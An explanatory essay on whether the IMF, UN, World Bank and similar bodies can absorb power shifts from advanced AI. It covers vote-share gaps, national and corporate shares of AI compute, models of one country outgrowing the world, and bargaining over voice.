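# Can existing international institutions absorb power shifts driven by advanced AI?

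## What does it mean for an institution to absorb a shift in power?

International institutions are the standing bodies and treaty arrangements through which states make or apply common rules. Several of the most important date from the 1940s: the United Nations (UN), the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, and the World Bank, which finances development. Their founders gave each member a share of influence over decisions, called its voice, and these shares broadly matched the balance of power at the time. That balance has since shifted, and the shares have been adjusted late or not at all. Advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work, including AI research, at or above expert level, could shift the balance again, and faster.

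*A Challenging Imperative* (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025), a Boston University report on IMF reform, compares China and Japan, which have nearly equal shares of IMF votes. China has 6.08 percent of the votes and produces over 18 percent of world output, while Japan has 6.14 percent of the votes and produces 3.5 percent of output. The output figures use purchasing-power parity (PPP), which values the same goods at the same price in every country.

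### Measuring the gap

A representation gap is the difference between a member's share of the votes and its share of the resource that the votes ought to reflect. China's share of the votes is about 12 percentage points below its share of output, and Japan's is 2.6 points above. Dividing vote share by output share makes members of different sizes easier to compare. A member whose two shares match scores 1, while China scores about 0.34 and Japan about 1.75, so Japan has roughly five times as many votes per unit of output as China.

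Vote shares can be compared with measures other than output. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives each country's share of world output, exports and population in 2025, and the table below shows the vote shares divided by each of these.

| Member | IMF votes (%) | Votes ÷ output (PPP) | Votes ÷ exports | Votes ÷ population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6.08 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Japan | 6.14 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
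| United States | 16.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.8 |

China has fewer votes than its economic size would justify on every measure, and Japan has more, though the size of the gap varies widely by measure. The United States has slightly more votes than its output would justify at purchasing power parity but fewer at market exchange rates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers. Successive US governments deliberately let their share fall to make room for new members and to cut their own financial commitment, while keeping enough votes for a veto.

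The two measures of output diverge because market exchange rates undervalue things that do not cross borders, such as haircuts and rents, which are cheap where wages are low. For 142 of the IMF's 190 members, Colodenco and colleagues calculate, output at PPP is larger than output at market rates. Market rates also jump about, so a currency crisis can shrink a country's share of the world economy while its factories turn out the same goods as before. The IMF has its own yardstick, a formula that blends output with trade, the variability of foreign receipts and reserves, and it gives China a smaller shortfall than output alone does. China's quota is 6.40 percent of the total against 14.61 percent under the formula. (A quota is a member's subscription; it largely sets the member's votes, its access to loans and its share of the reserve assets that the IMF issues.)

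Any claim that a state has less than its fair share of votes depends on the measure used, and states tend to prefer the measure that favors them. The gaps are still real, because no measure in the table brings China's figure close to Japan's.

### Four ways of sharing voice

Most institutions do not try to match votes to any resource. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note, cites a count of 266 organisations from the decades after the Second World War, in which around 45 percent used majority voting, 35 percent required unanimity and 20 percent weighted their members' votes.

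The UN General Assembly gives each state one vote, so Namibia's vote counts as much as China's. The IMF allocates most votes by quota and divides about 5.5 percent of the total equally among members as "basic votes." These raise Namibia's share from 0.04 percent of quotas to 0.07 percent of votes and lower the United States' share from 17.4 to 16.5 percent. Changes to quotas need 85 percent approval, which gives the United States a blocking share, enough votes to stop a decision alone. In the UN Security Council, a resolution on a matter of substance needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto it by voting against. NATO works by consensus, so any ally can block a decision by objecting.

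The legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, whom Forethought cites, argue that voting rules requiring more agreement slow decisions but make it harder for a majority to exploit the states it outvotes. Weighted votes make it easier to bring powerful states in, but weaker members then face a higher risk of exploitation and tend to comply less.

Voting rules also differ in how they respond to shifts in power. In the General Assembly, a rising state gains no votes however rich it becomes. To gain a permanent seat on the Security Council, it needs an amendment to the UN Charter, which every permanent member must ratify. Under consensus, every state already has a veto, so a rising state's new strength shows in how seriously the others take its threat to walk out. Only weighted voting includes a routine procedure for changing voting shares. The IMF's governors, for example, must review quotas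 at least every five years, though a review may not change them.

Members have formal voice through votes, seats and vetoes, and informal voice through staff, money and control of the agenda. Informal voice can matter more from day to day. The IMF's Executive Board seeks consensus and rarely holds a formal vote, though everyone on it can work out how a vote would go. By convention a European runs the IMF and an American runs the World Bank. In 2011 the IMF added another deputy managing director post, which by custom goes to a Chinese citizen.

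A state's informal voice can exceed its share of the votes. The Congressional Research Service recounts reports that Chinese officials pressed World Bank staff to improve China's rating in a leading publication and blocked a report recommending reform of China's state-owned companies. Yet China holds only 5.75 percent of the votes in the Bank's arm that lends mainly to middle-income countries and 2.55 percent in its arm for the poorest, according to the Bank's data page *China* (2026). A large borrower and lender can evidently get things its votes would not win. But customs and private requests bind nobody, and other members can withdraw a customary post far more easily than a quota share, so informal voice is a poor substitute for votes if a state wants lasting influence.

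### Accommodation, resistance, bypass and rival orders

A power shift is a marked change, within about a decade or less, in how the resources that matter in a field are divided among states. An institution absorbs the shift when its members agree to reforms that give the stronger state more say, and the institution keeps its functions. This is called accommodation. It requires that an agreement already in force has given that state a seat or a larger share of the votes, and that states still make the important decisions in that body.

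The first condition is stricter than it looks, as a recent IMF reform shows. In December 2023 the IMF's members approved a 50 percent increase in quotas. Reuters (2026) reported in April 2026 that the increase was still awaiting approval from the US Congress. In May the Executive Board moved the deadline for members' consent to November 15 (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026). Even once in force, the increase would raise every quota in the same proportion, so the IMF would have more money to lend but China's gap would stay the same.

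Resistance means that the members with more say refuse or delay a reallocation. It shows in reviews that end with every share unchanged, and in agreed reforms that remain unratified while the gap between members' shares and their actual power grows. An institution can survive resistance for a long time if states keep using it.

When states stop making decisions through an institution and no formal replacement appears, the result is bypass. Bypass can be hard to see because the institution's meetings, budgets and resolutions may all continue. The evidence is that decisions it used to make now come from bilateral deals, small clubs or one state acting alone. Late reform does not reverse this by itself. An institution that no longer decides anything is still bypassed, even if it offers generous new vote shares.

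A rival order exists when separate sets of institutions, with different leaders and different rules, cover the same field. The sign of one is that states can take the same business to either set or have to choose between them. A single new institution is weak evidence of a rival order. China led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016, and holds 26.4 percent of its votes. Observers widely cite China's discontent with the older lenders as one motive. Yet China stayed in the IMF and the World Bank, and Britain and the Netherlands joined the new bank without leaving the old ones. Institutions can divide the work between them when their memberships overlap, but not when they form two closed camps.

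Real cases will often mix these outcomes. Reforms after the financial crisis of 2008–2009 made China the third-largest holder of votes at both the IMF and the World Bank, but it still has the widest gap of any member between its share of votes and its share of output. The direction and speed of a change therefore matter as much as how it is classified.

### What an outdated allocation costs, and what stability is worth

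Members who think their voice too small have three obvious ways to show it. They can withhold money, ignore decisions, or leave.

China has too few votes in international institutions but has been willing to pay more, including into funds where contributions buy few or no votes. Other members are the main limit on its core contributions, because a larger quota would also give China more votes. The institution therefore forgoes money that China is ready to provide. The strongest member sometimes withholds money too. The United States used political pressure to obtain a ceiling on its UN dues, against strong opposition from other members, and as a result pays a smaller share of its output than the other members of the G7 group of large advanced economies. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (Druschke and Nievas, 2026) traces that ceiling in a study of more than 60 international organisations since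 1920.

Disregard for decisions is harder to measure. The Congressional Research Service summarises a common argument that developing countries that see the IMF and the World Bank as Western instruments may be slower to ask for loans or follow advice. This is plausible, but such reluctance is hard to distinguish from ordinary dislike of loan conditions. Departure is the clearest signal and the rarest. Germany and Japan withdrew from the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, in 1933, and Italy followed in 1937. All three had held permanent seats on its Council, so a lack of formal voice does not explain every exit.

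Keeping an old allocation may also have advantages. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* that the founders of the major post-war bodies wrote in legal safeguards to balance strong and weak states, and that such rules can keep cooperation stable while power shifts. A small state accepts obligations more readily if a stronger one cannot rewrite the terms at the first chance. Constantly adjusting votes to match output at market exchange rates would make them rise and fall with currencies, and every revision would reopen a dispute over status that the members had settled.

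The 85 percent rule is a safeguard, but it also lets the United States block any reform that would take its voting share below the level needed for a veto. Colodenco and colleagues quote the economist Paulo Nogueira Batista Jr.: "veto power is used to protect veto power." Stability is a good argument for changing shares slowly and by known procedures, but a much weaker one for a procedure that the country that benefits most from the current shares can always halt.

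### Should voice follow power at all?

The discussion so far has treated a mismatch between votes and economic weight as a defect, but many people dispute that, for differing reasons.

One objection to weighting votes by economic size appeals to the equality of states. The IMF gives each member the same number of basic votes, which made up 11.3 percent of all votes at the founding, around 16 percent in the late 1950s, 2 percent just before the 2008 reform, and 5.5 percent now. Another objection appeals to the equality of people. Druschke and Nievas calculate that a citizen of a rich country has about 14 times the IMF voting power of a citizen of a poorer one. They add that, relative to output, one percent of the votes costs the poorest fifth of countries about 26 times as much as it costs the richest fifth. National democracies gave up weighting votes by wealth long ago. Under Swedish rules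 in force from 1865 to 1911, votes rose with income, property and taxes paid, and in some municipalities a single voter had more than half of the total.

Another objection is that quotas don't reflect need. The countries most likely to borrow from the IMF, and so to be bound by its conditions, have the smallest quotas, and Germany's quota alone equals that of all African countries combined. Matching votes to economic weight would not help them. If members applied the present formula strictly, China's quota share would more than double, but the combined share of all other emerging and developing countries would fall by a quarter of a percentage point, and that of the poorest quarter of the membership would fall from 3.44 to 2.85 percent. Giving rising powers more voice is therefore a separate demand from giving poor countries more voice, although the same speeches often call for both.

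Those who want votes to follow resources can answer that the comparison with national democracy fails because states can stay out or leave. A taxpayer who dislikes the result of an election still has to pay, but a state can rely on its outside option, which is what it can get by acting alone, through another body or through a new one. Allocating votes by population would give India 18.2 percent and China 17.5, enough for each to block any decision that needs 85 percent, and would leave the United States with 4.3. It is hard to imagine the United States staying on those terms. The International Seabed Authority, which governs mining of the deep ocean floor, is a milder example. Its members did not adopt weighted voting, and Forethought tentatively suggests that this kept the United States from joining.

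On this view, an institution has to match voice to power to keep powerful states participating, but that does not make the match fair. Druschke and Nievas found that countries closely aligned with the G7 received around 70 percent of the payments from the World Bank's main lending arm, though they had 52 percent of the developing world's people. At the UN, where money buys votes much less directly, the share going to countries aligned with the permanent members of the Security Council was about 20 percent. Governments may align themselves first because they expect loans. The pattern also appears when elections bring new governments to power, but Druschke and Nievas treat it as a strong association, not proof. If alignment does bring more lending, the states that an institution most needs to keep are also the ones best able to steer it toward their own interests.

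Advanced AI depends on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, which no voting rule described above takes into account. Compute can be counted in AI chips, and companies own much of it, though they have no vote in any of these bodies. The General Assembly's voting rule ignores resources, and the IMF's formula would reflect an AI lead only after it had turned into output, trade or reserves. In October 2026 the committee of ministers and central bankers that guides the IMF noted that rapid progress in AI adds to the risk of divergence, according to TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*, a Chinese-language news report. At the same meeting China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, asked for agreement on a new quota formula, with a timetable. The IMF reviews quotas about every five years, and the last review left countries' shares unchanged. A lead in AI could build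 up over two or three years, entirely between two reviews.

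## How much power could advanced AI move, and to whom?

The United States has most of the world's AI compute, and its share is growing. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that 72 percent of the compute acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch works mainly from customs records, which capture most of the trade because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same estimates, says the US share of newly acquired compute reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but many are weaker models, so its share of processing power is lower.

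Chinese production is unlikely to close this gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as the US company Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Figures for China are less certain than those for the United States. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

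Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's AI clusters and China had 15 percent. Germany, Japan and France, which used to be strong in supercomputing, had marginal shares.

### Location, ownership and use

A chip can be located in one country, owned from another and used from a third. China's share changes by a factor of more than two depending on whether chips are counted by location, owner or user.

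| Measure | China's share of world AI compute |
|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own (end of 2025) | just over 5% |
| Chips located in China (acquired since 2022) | about 10% |
| Compute that Chinese users can reach, including rented and smuggled chips | about 12.5% |

The ownership figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and leaves out smuggled chips and the foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent capacity. Smuggling alone explains much of the gap between 5 and 10 percent. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses indictments, press investigations and reports from the grey market inside China to estimate that a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the peak computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, the industry's common unit.) That would be about 3 percent of the world's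 stock and a third of China's. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is discovered. The highest of the three figures, from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, also counts the cloud capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Location and ownership give governments different kinds of influence. A government can inspect, tax or shut down a data center on its territory, and it can regulate a company headquartered there, but it often has only one kind of influence. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and records where each country appears. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions, but production on Swiss territory accounts for only one. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four through production on its territory. Neither kind of link is enough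 to show that a government controls a position.

Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's cumulative AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about 25 percent, roughly five times as much as all Chinese companies combined. Developers of leading models often rent their compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes it to those companies. The top developers do not yet use most of the world's compute, but Epoch AI thinks they may use a much larger share within a few years.

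Compute matters for power because developers can turn it into research and labor. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much compute as China. More compute lets a developer run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers, though with diminishing returns. The paper estimates that a leading US developer with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart does research about 1.9 times as fast.

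The advantage is larger once the models are deployed, since nine times the compute runs about nine times as many AI workers. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and each spends half a unit on research. The United States would have 8.5 units left and China 0.5, which gives the United States 17 times as much to use in its economy or armed forces. These ratios are rough, and other estimates of the US compute advantage are nearer seven to one.

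### How an initial lead could widen

None of this yet shows that a lead in AI would change countries' shares of world output, which the IMF's quota formula partly reflects. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues that it could change them enormously. He calls the essay speculative and leaves out military action to ask whether a country could come to dominate through economic growth alone.

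Output in most countries has grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same rate, their relative size doesn't change. The US economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and at equal growth rates it still would be in a century.

Advanced AI, together with robots that can do physical work, could break this pattern. People cannot buy more workers by producing more goods, at least not quickly. But an economy whose workers are AI systems and robots can spend its output on building more of them, and these produce more output, which pays for still more workers. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Davidson represents this with a hyperbolic equation:

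Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the time since then, and k measures the strength of the feedback. The equation implies that a country's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output. If two countries have the same k, the larger one therefore grows faster, which increases its advantage the next year.

In a hypothetical world of two countries that do not trade with or copy each other, country A starts with an output of 60 and country B with 40. If k is 0.0005, A initially grows 3 percent a year and B 2 percent.

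| Year | Output of A | Growth rate of A | Output of B | Growth rate of B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3% | 40 | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 4.3% | 50 | 2.5% | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 7.5% | 67 | 3.3% | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 30% | 100 | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 300% | 118 | 5.9% | 98% |

B's output never shrinks and nearly triples in 33 years, but B still ends up with 2 percent of the total. Most of the change in shares happens very late, and A gains only three percentage points in the first ten years.

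The equation cannot hold forever, because in this example it makes A's output infinite a few months after year 33. It describes a phase of accelerating growth that must end when technology or resources reach their limits, and Davidson accepts that the countries left behind would then start catching up. The argument also depends on very fast growth before that point, with output eventually doubling at least every couple of years. Davidson thinks doubling in weeks is plausible at the limit of technology.

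### Trade and the threshold of one half

Once countries trade, their growth depends on the size of their trading bloc. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output at market exchange rates. If the other 75 percent traded freely among themselves, they would form an economy three times as large and outgrow the United States. A country can only be sure of outgrowing the rest if it starts with more than half of world output. The threshold is lower if the others fail to act together, which is quite possible because China, India and the European Union often put up barriers against each other.

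Davidson gives two ways a country or bloc could pass half of world output. The first is growth like Britain's during the industrial revolution, when its share of world output rose eightfold. A similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The arithmetic works if the multiplier applies to the ratio of US output to everyone else's, which would go from 25 to 75 to 200 to 75, or about 73 percent of the total. It cannot apply to the share itself, since eight times 25 percent is 200 percent. The second way is for the United States and its allies to outgrow the others as a bloc, which requires no initial rise because together they already produce more than half of world output.

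The historical analogy is the weaker of the two. Britain's rise took more than a century and depended on much else besides a lead in one technology. The starting point also depends on the measure, as IMF vote shares did. At purchasing-power parity, the United States produces about 15 percent of world output, and the same calculation gives 59 percent. China produces nearly 20 percent by that measure, so it would start as the larger economy. Davidson allows that China could pass half of world output if it came to lead in AI, especially if building the most capable systems required a huge industrial expansion.

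### Foreign suppliers

No country could easily supply itself with advanced AI chips. Virtually all the advanced chips behind the leading AI models come from Taiwan, according to Lawfare, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* lists advanced wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the three bottlenecks in making them. The Taiwanese company TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity to make 3-nanometer chips. China supplies more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers buy and has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

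Davidson replies that a leading country could withstand cutting these ties. If a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with 60 percent of the total would still have 60 percent. It could then outgrow the others, and if growth were fast enough it would recover its lost output within months or even weeks. Its rivals would know this, so it could probably negotiate favorable terms without breaking off trade. It could also withdraw gradually.

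The reply assumes that the losses are equal. If the leader's output instead fell to a third and everyone else's only to a half, a lead of 60 to 40 would become 20 to 20, and the leader would lose its majority. The evidence favors the United States over China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in the semiconductor supply chain. But the United States would do itself much more damage if it also cut itself off from Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes machines that no chipmaker elsewhere can replace quickly. Dependence on suppliers is therefore a serious objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the world alone, but a much weaker objection when applied to a US-led bloc that includes the main suppliers.

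### Copying the leader

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is technological diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors to other countries and firms. Copying a technology is easier than discovering it, which helped Japan and later China grow much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. This has already happened with AI. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, made the method easier to reproduce, and the Chinese company DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying and improving US training techniques. Rivals can also train their own systems on the answers of a model they pay to use, and they can take apart any chip or robot they manage to buy.

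The current gap between US and Chinese models is small compared with the gap in compute. In *America and China*, an essay in the Hoover Institution publication Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang estimates that US developers lead their Chinese counterparts by six to nine months and have about seven times the compute. Knowledge about AI evidently crosses borders faster than the capacity to manufacture chips. A country that fell behind might therefore have good models but be able to run far fewer AI workers.

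Commerce would spread the technology further. AI supplies cognitive labor, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States. Davidson imagines US AI systems instructing German workers how to use existing German factories to build better robots. US companies would make a lot of money from this, but the robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. Competition among US developers would lower the price of their services and leave more of the gain in Germany, while a single developer could charge monopoly prices.

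To stop this, the US government would have to bar its own companies from many profitable sales, accepting lower output in return for a larger share of the world's total. Governments do not usually make that choice, and other democracies would resent it. Davidson sees two situations in which a government might. A small group could seize control of the state and run it with obedient AI systems, or a bloc of allies could extend the current controls on chip exports to try to outgrow authoritarian countries for security reasons.

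A bloc that excluded others would also set a precedent for its own members. If countries with 51 percent of world output outgrew the rest, a subset of them could then do the same to its former partners, so smaller allies would have reason to worry. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together. It is hard to say whether that would be enough for a middle power, meaning a state such as France, Japan, India or Brazil that has real economic or diplomatic weight but does not lead in AI. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion.

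A large lead could also become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so far more is available in space. If a country with 90 percent of world output also took 90 percent of the energy and materials available in space, it would keep its lead even after other countries copied its technology.

### Reasons to expect a slower or smaller shift

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a very different account of how technology changes the ranking of states. He argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology, one with uses in most industries, through its whole economy, rather than by inventing and monopolising the newest industries, as many people think. This spread takes decades and depends less on star inventors than on how many ordinary engineers a country trains and how closely its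 companies and universities work together.

Ding uses historical cases to compare the two views. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain in productivity. Ding explains this by the spread of machine tools and mechanical engineering across American manufacturing. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to become the leading economy. It did not, and Ding says this is because more American industries used computers.

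If Ding is right, a 72 percent share of compute is a poor predictor of future power. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that counting only chips, models and cloud services overstates US strength in today's competition and leaves out fields such as raw materials, next-generation mobile networks and consumer devices, in which China could win large markets. Ding still thinks the United States is better placed for a long contest over adoption, because China is worse at spreading new technologies than its research record suggests.

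Davidson and Ding disagree mainly about what limits adoption. In Ding's cases, countries lacked people with the right skills and needed a generation or more to train them. Advanced AI might supply those skills by redesigning a factory, writing its software and directing its staff. If so, the historical delays would be a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread. But if the delays come from regulation, old equipment and slow management, skilled AI systems would shorten them by much less. Historical cases can't settle the disagreement because no earlier technology could do the skilled work needed to adopt it.

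Most economists do not expect a large acceleration, as Davidson acknowledges. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years. It multiplies the share of work that AI will profitably affect in that time, about 4.6 percent, by the average cost saving on that work, about 15 percent. These inputs reflect the first generation of chatbots and are much too low for the AI considered here, which could do most cognitive work. But raising the share of work to 50 percent, with the same saving on each task, would still yield a gain of only 7.5 percent. The method counts savings on work that people already do and leaves out the feedback in which output pays for more AI workers. The main disagreement with Davidson is over whether that feedback exists.

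Forecasts that compare countries mostly assume more modest AI, and they still find uneven gains. *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), an IMF working paper by Cerutti and colleagues, models the world economy using how much of each country's work AI can affect, how well prepared the country is to use it, and whether it has access to the necessary data and technology. The estimated boost to growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow the difference, but probably not remove it.

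In *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), the United Nations Development Programme says AI could add around two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific, but countries without reliable electricity, internet access and digital skills may miss most of it. It warns that AI could reverse the long trend of poorer countries catching up with richer ones.

Unequal gains of this size would barely change the balance between large economies. If AI raised US output by an extra 5 percent over ten years and everyone else's by 2 percent, the US share of world output would rise from 25 to about 25.5 percent. In Davidson's scenario, it would reach 70 percent. The evidence is not yet strong enough to rule out either outcome, and an institution that could easily absorb the smaller shift might fail to absorb the larger one.

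### Four patterns of gain and loss

The effect on institutions depends on who gains power as well as how much they gain. Four patterns cover most of the possibilities, and several could happen together.

Advanced AI may strengthen an already dominant state. The data on chips suggest this, since the United States has the most compute, the leading developers and a growing share of new capacity. It also has a veto in the Security Council and a blocking share of votes at the IMF. A larger economy would give it a claim to more votes, but the greater effect might be on its outside option, because a state with most of the world's AI workers would lose less by acting alone.

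An underrepresented state may gain instead. China is the obvious candidate. It already has far fewer IMF votes than its output would justify, and any further rise would widen the gap. It could gain despite its shortage of chips if models kept spreading within months, if factories and robots came to matter more than research, or if Chinese companies adopted AI across the economy faster than their competitors. India could also gain through adoption alone, though it starts from a smaller industrial base.

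Companies may gain more than any state. Five of them own most of the world's compute, and a government that wants to use advanced AI may have to buy it from them. Davidson also finds it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that one company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital, which totals about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion of self-replicating factories and robots would need nine doublings, to $512 trillion, before its rivals caught up. If its lead lasted nine months, its capital would have to double every month. Davidson initially expected capital to double in about a year, but later came to think that faster growth was more likely.

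Governments would have strong national security reasons to stop such a company long before it succeeded. A less extreme shift could happen without such growth if companies held skills and computing capacity that the state lacked. US power and the power of US companies would then no longer be the same thing. Intergovernmental bodies have no obvious way to represent that difference, and whether companies should have their own seats is a separate problem.

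Middle powers may lose economic weight while keeping their formal place in international institutions. If the US share of world output rose from 25 to 70 percent, the share of all other countries would fall from 75 to 30. If they all lost in proportion, a country that now has 4 percent would have 1.6. But if world output also tripled, that country would produce 20 percent more than it does now. Its citizens might hardly notice the lost share, and its diplomats would still have the votes, seats and vetoes that earlier agreements gave them. Countries that control an essential part of the supply chain, such as the Netherlands with its chipmaking machines, could keep more influence than their output suggests, as long as nobody else learned to replace what they supply.

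## Why do some institutions give rising powers more voice while others refuse?

Political scientists first studied this problem as a cause of war. In *World Politics* (1958), A. F. K. Organski argued that the strongest state of an era builds an international order that suits it and shares the privileges with its allies. Other states industrialise at different times and speeds, and a state that grows strong late finds the privileges already taken. Organski expected war to be most likely when such a state is dissatisfied and draws level with the leader. Scholars call this power transition theory.

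Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the idea in *The War Ledger* (1980) on the strongest states since the late nineteenth century. Major wars between them broke out only when one was overtaking another, but about half of the overtakings did not lead to war. Overtaking may therefore be necessary for such a war, but other factors determine whether one breaks out.

Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that a state tries to change the international order when it expects the benefits to exceed the costs. Growth lowers the cost for a rising state, while the leader's costs of defending the order tend to rise faster than its income. As a result, the states that run the system hold less and less of the power. Gilpin allowed that negotiation could bring control back in line with power but thought that war usually had, from Athens and Sparta to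 the two World Wars.

These theories treat the order as a whole, so they cannot explain why one institution reallocates votes while another with the same members in the same city does not. Japan had the world's second-largest economy in 1980 but ranked fifth in IMF votes. It never fought over this, and it got what it wanted sooner in some bodies than in others.

### How easily members can replace an institution

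Phillip Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017) explains the difference by comparing institutions with firms. A firm can treat its customers badly for years if they have nowhere else to go. Institutions also face more or less competition depending on their field, and on this account those that face more have a stronger reason to give rising powers more voice.

The competition an institution faces depends on network effects and entry barriers. A network effect exists when a service becomes more useful to each user as more people use it, as with a telephone system. An entry barrier is an obstacle that a newcomer must overcome before it can compete. States can easily replace an institution with another body, a bilateral deal or a private supplier when both are weak, but mostly cannot when either is strong.

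Development aid is a competitive field because donors of any size, public or private, can pay for a road. But a lender that wants to stop financial crises needs a lot of money quickly, access to sensitive information about many economies, and a membership broad enough to give political cover for harsh loan conditions. Lipscy told Stanford News in *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries* that a rival to the IMF would need all of these from the start.

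The easier an institution is to replace, the more credibly its members can threaten to leave. An institution with competitors has to adjust or lose members, and it may collapse if enough of them go. An institution without competitors can refuse to adjust and still remain important. An outdated allocation of votes is therefore weak evidence of decline by itself, since it can mean that members have nowhere else to go.

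An early allocation can have lasting effects. Lipscy describes a "World War II effect," in which the winners of that war still have more than their share of votes and senior posts. In 2012, France had 337 high-ranking officers in international organisations and Germany had 260, while Japan had 49, fewer than Australia or Canada.

### How much incumbents will concede

An example with invented numbers shows how an outside option can win a state more votes. A rising state, R, has 18 percent of the resource that matters in some field but only 6 percent of the votes in the institution that governs that field. Membership is worth 60 units a year to R regardless of its votes, plus 2 units for each percentage point of votes, because votes let R steer decisions. Membership with v percent of the votes is therefore worth 60 + 2v, so R now gets 72.

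The rising power, R, stays as long as membership is worth at least as much to it as its outside option. The incumbents, who would have to give up votes, lose 2 units for each percentage point they concede and would lose 30 if R left. They will therefore concede only as much as it takes to keep R, up to 15 points, which would bring R to 21 percent of the votes.

| Value of R's outside option | Vote share that R needs in order to stay | Response of the incumbents |
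|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% or less | They concede nothing, and R stays |
| 80 | 10% | They concede 4 points, and R stays |
| 110 | 25% | They refuse, because 19 points would cost them 38, and R leaves |

R holds 18 percent of the resource in every row, but it can end up with 6 percent of the votes, 10 percent or none. The incumbents give R votes because it can leave, so R's strength matters only if it improves that ability. Even the successful bargain gives R 8 percentage points less than a proportional share.

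The example assumes that everyone knows the numbers. If R's outside option is worth 80 but the incumbents think it is worth 70, they will concede nothing, and R will leave although both sides would have preferred a deal. R has an incentive to exaggerate, so the incumbents have reason to doubt what it tells them. R also can't promise to stop at 10 percent. If its outside option keeps improving, it will ask again, and incumbents who foresee this may prefer to fight now.

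Leaving an institution also brings losses that make R's outside option less valuable. States that leave lose material benefits and some credibility as partners, according to a Cambridge University Press blog post on *Exit from International Organizations*, a book by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas. Exits have been infrequent, with peaks around world wars and other upheavals.

### ICANN, a body that is hard to replace

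The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the domain name system, which translates internet names into the numeric addresses computers use to find each other. At the top of the system is a single list, the root zone, which records who runs each ending, such as .com or .jp. ICANN is a California non-profit founded in 1998, and until 2016 it managed the list under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. Governments advise ICANN through a committee but do not run it.

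Rivals to ICANN face low entry barriers. The root zone has fewer than 2,000 domain endings, anyone can download it, and a competent team could publish a rival list within days. But a network effect protects ICANN. A name in a rival list works only for people whose computers consult that list, and if two lists disagree, the same name can lead to different websites. Everyone, including governments that dislike who controls the current list, wants to use the list that everyone else uses.

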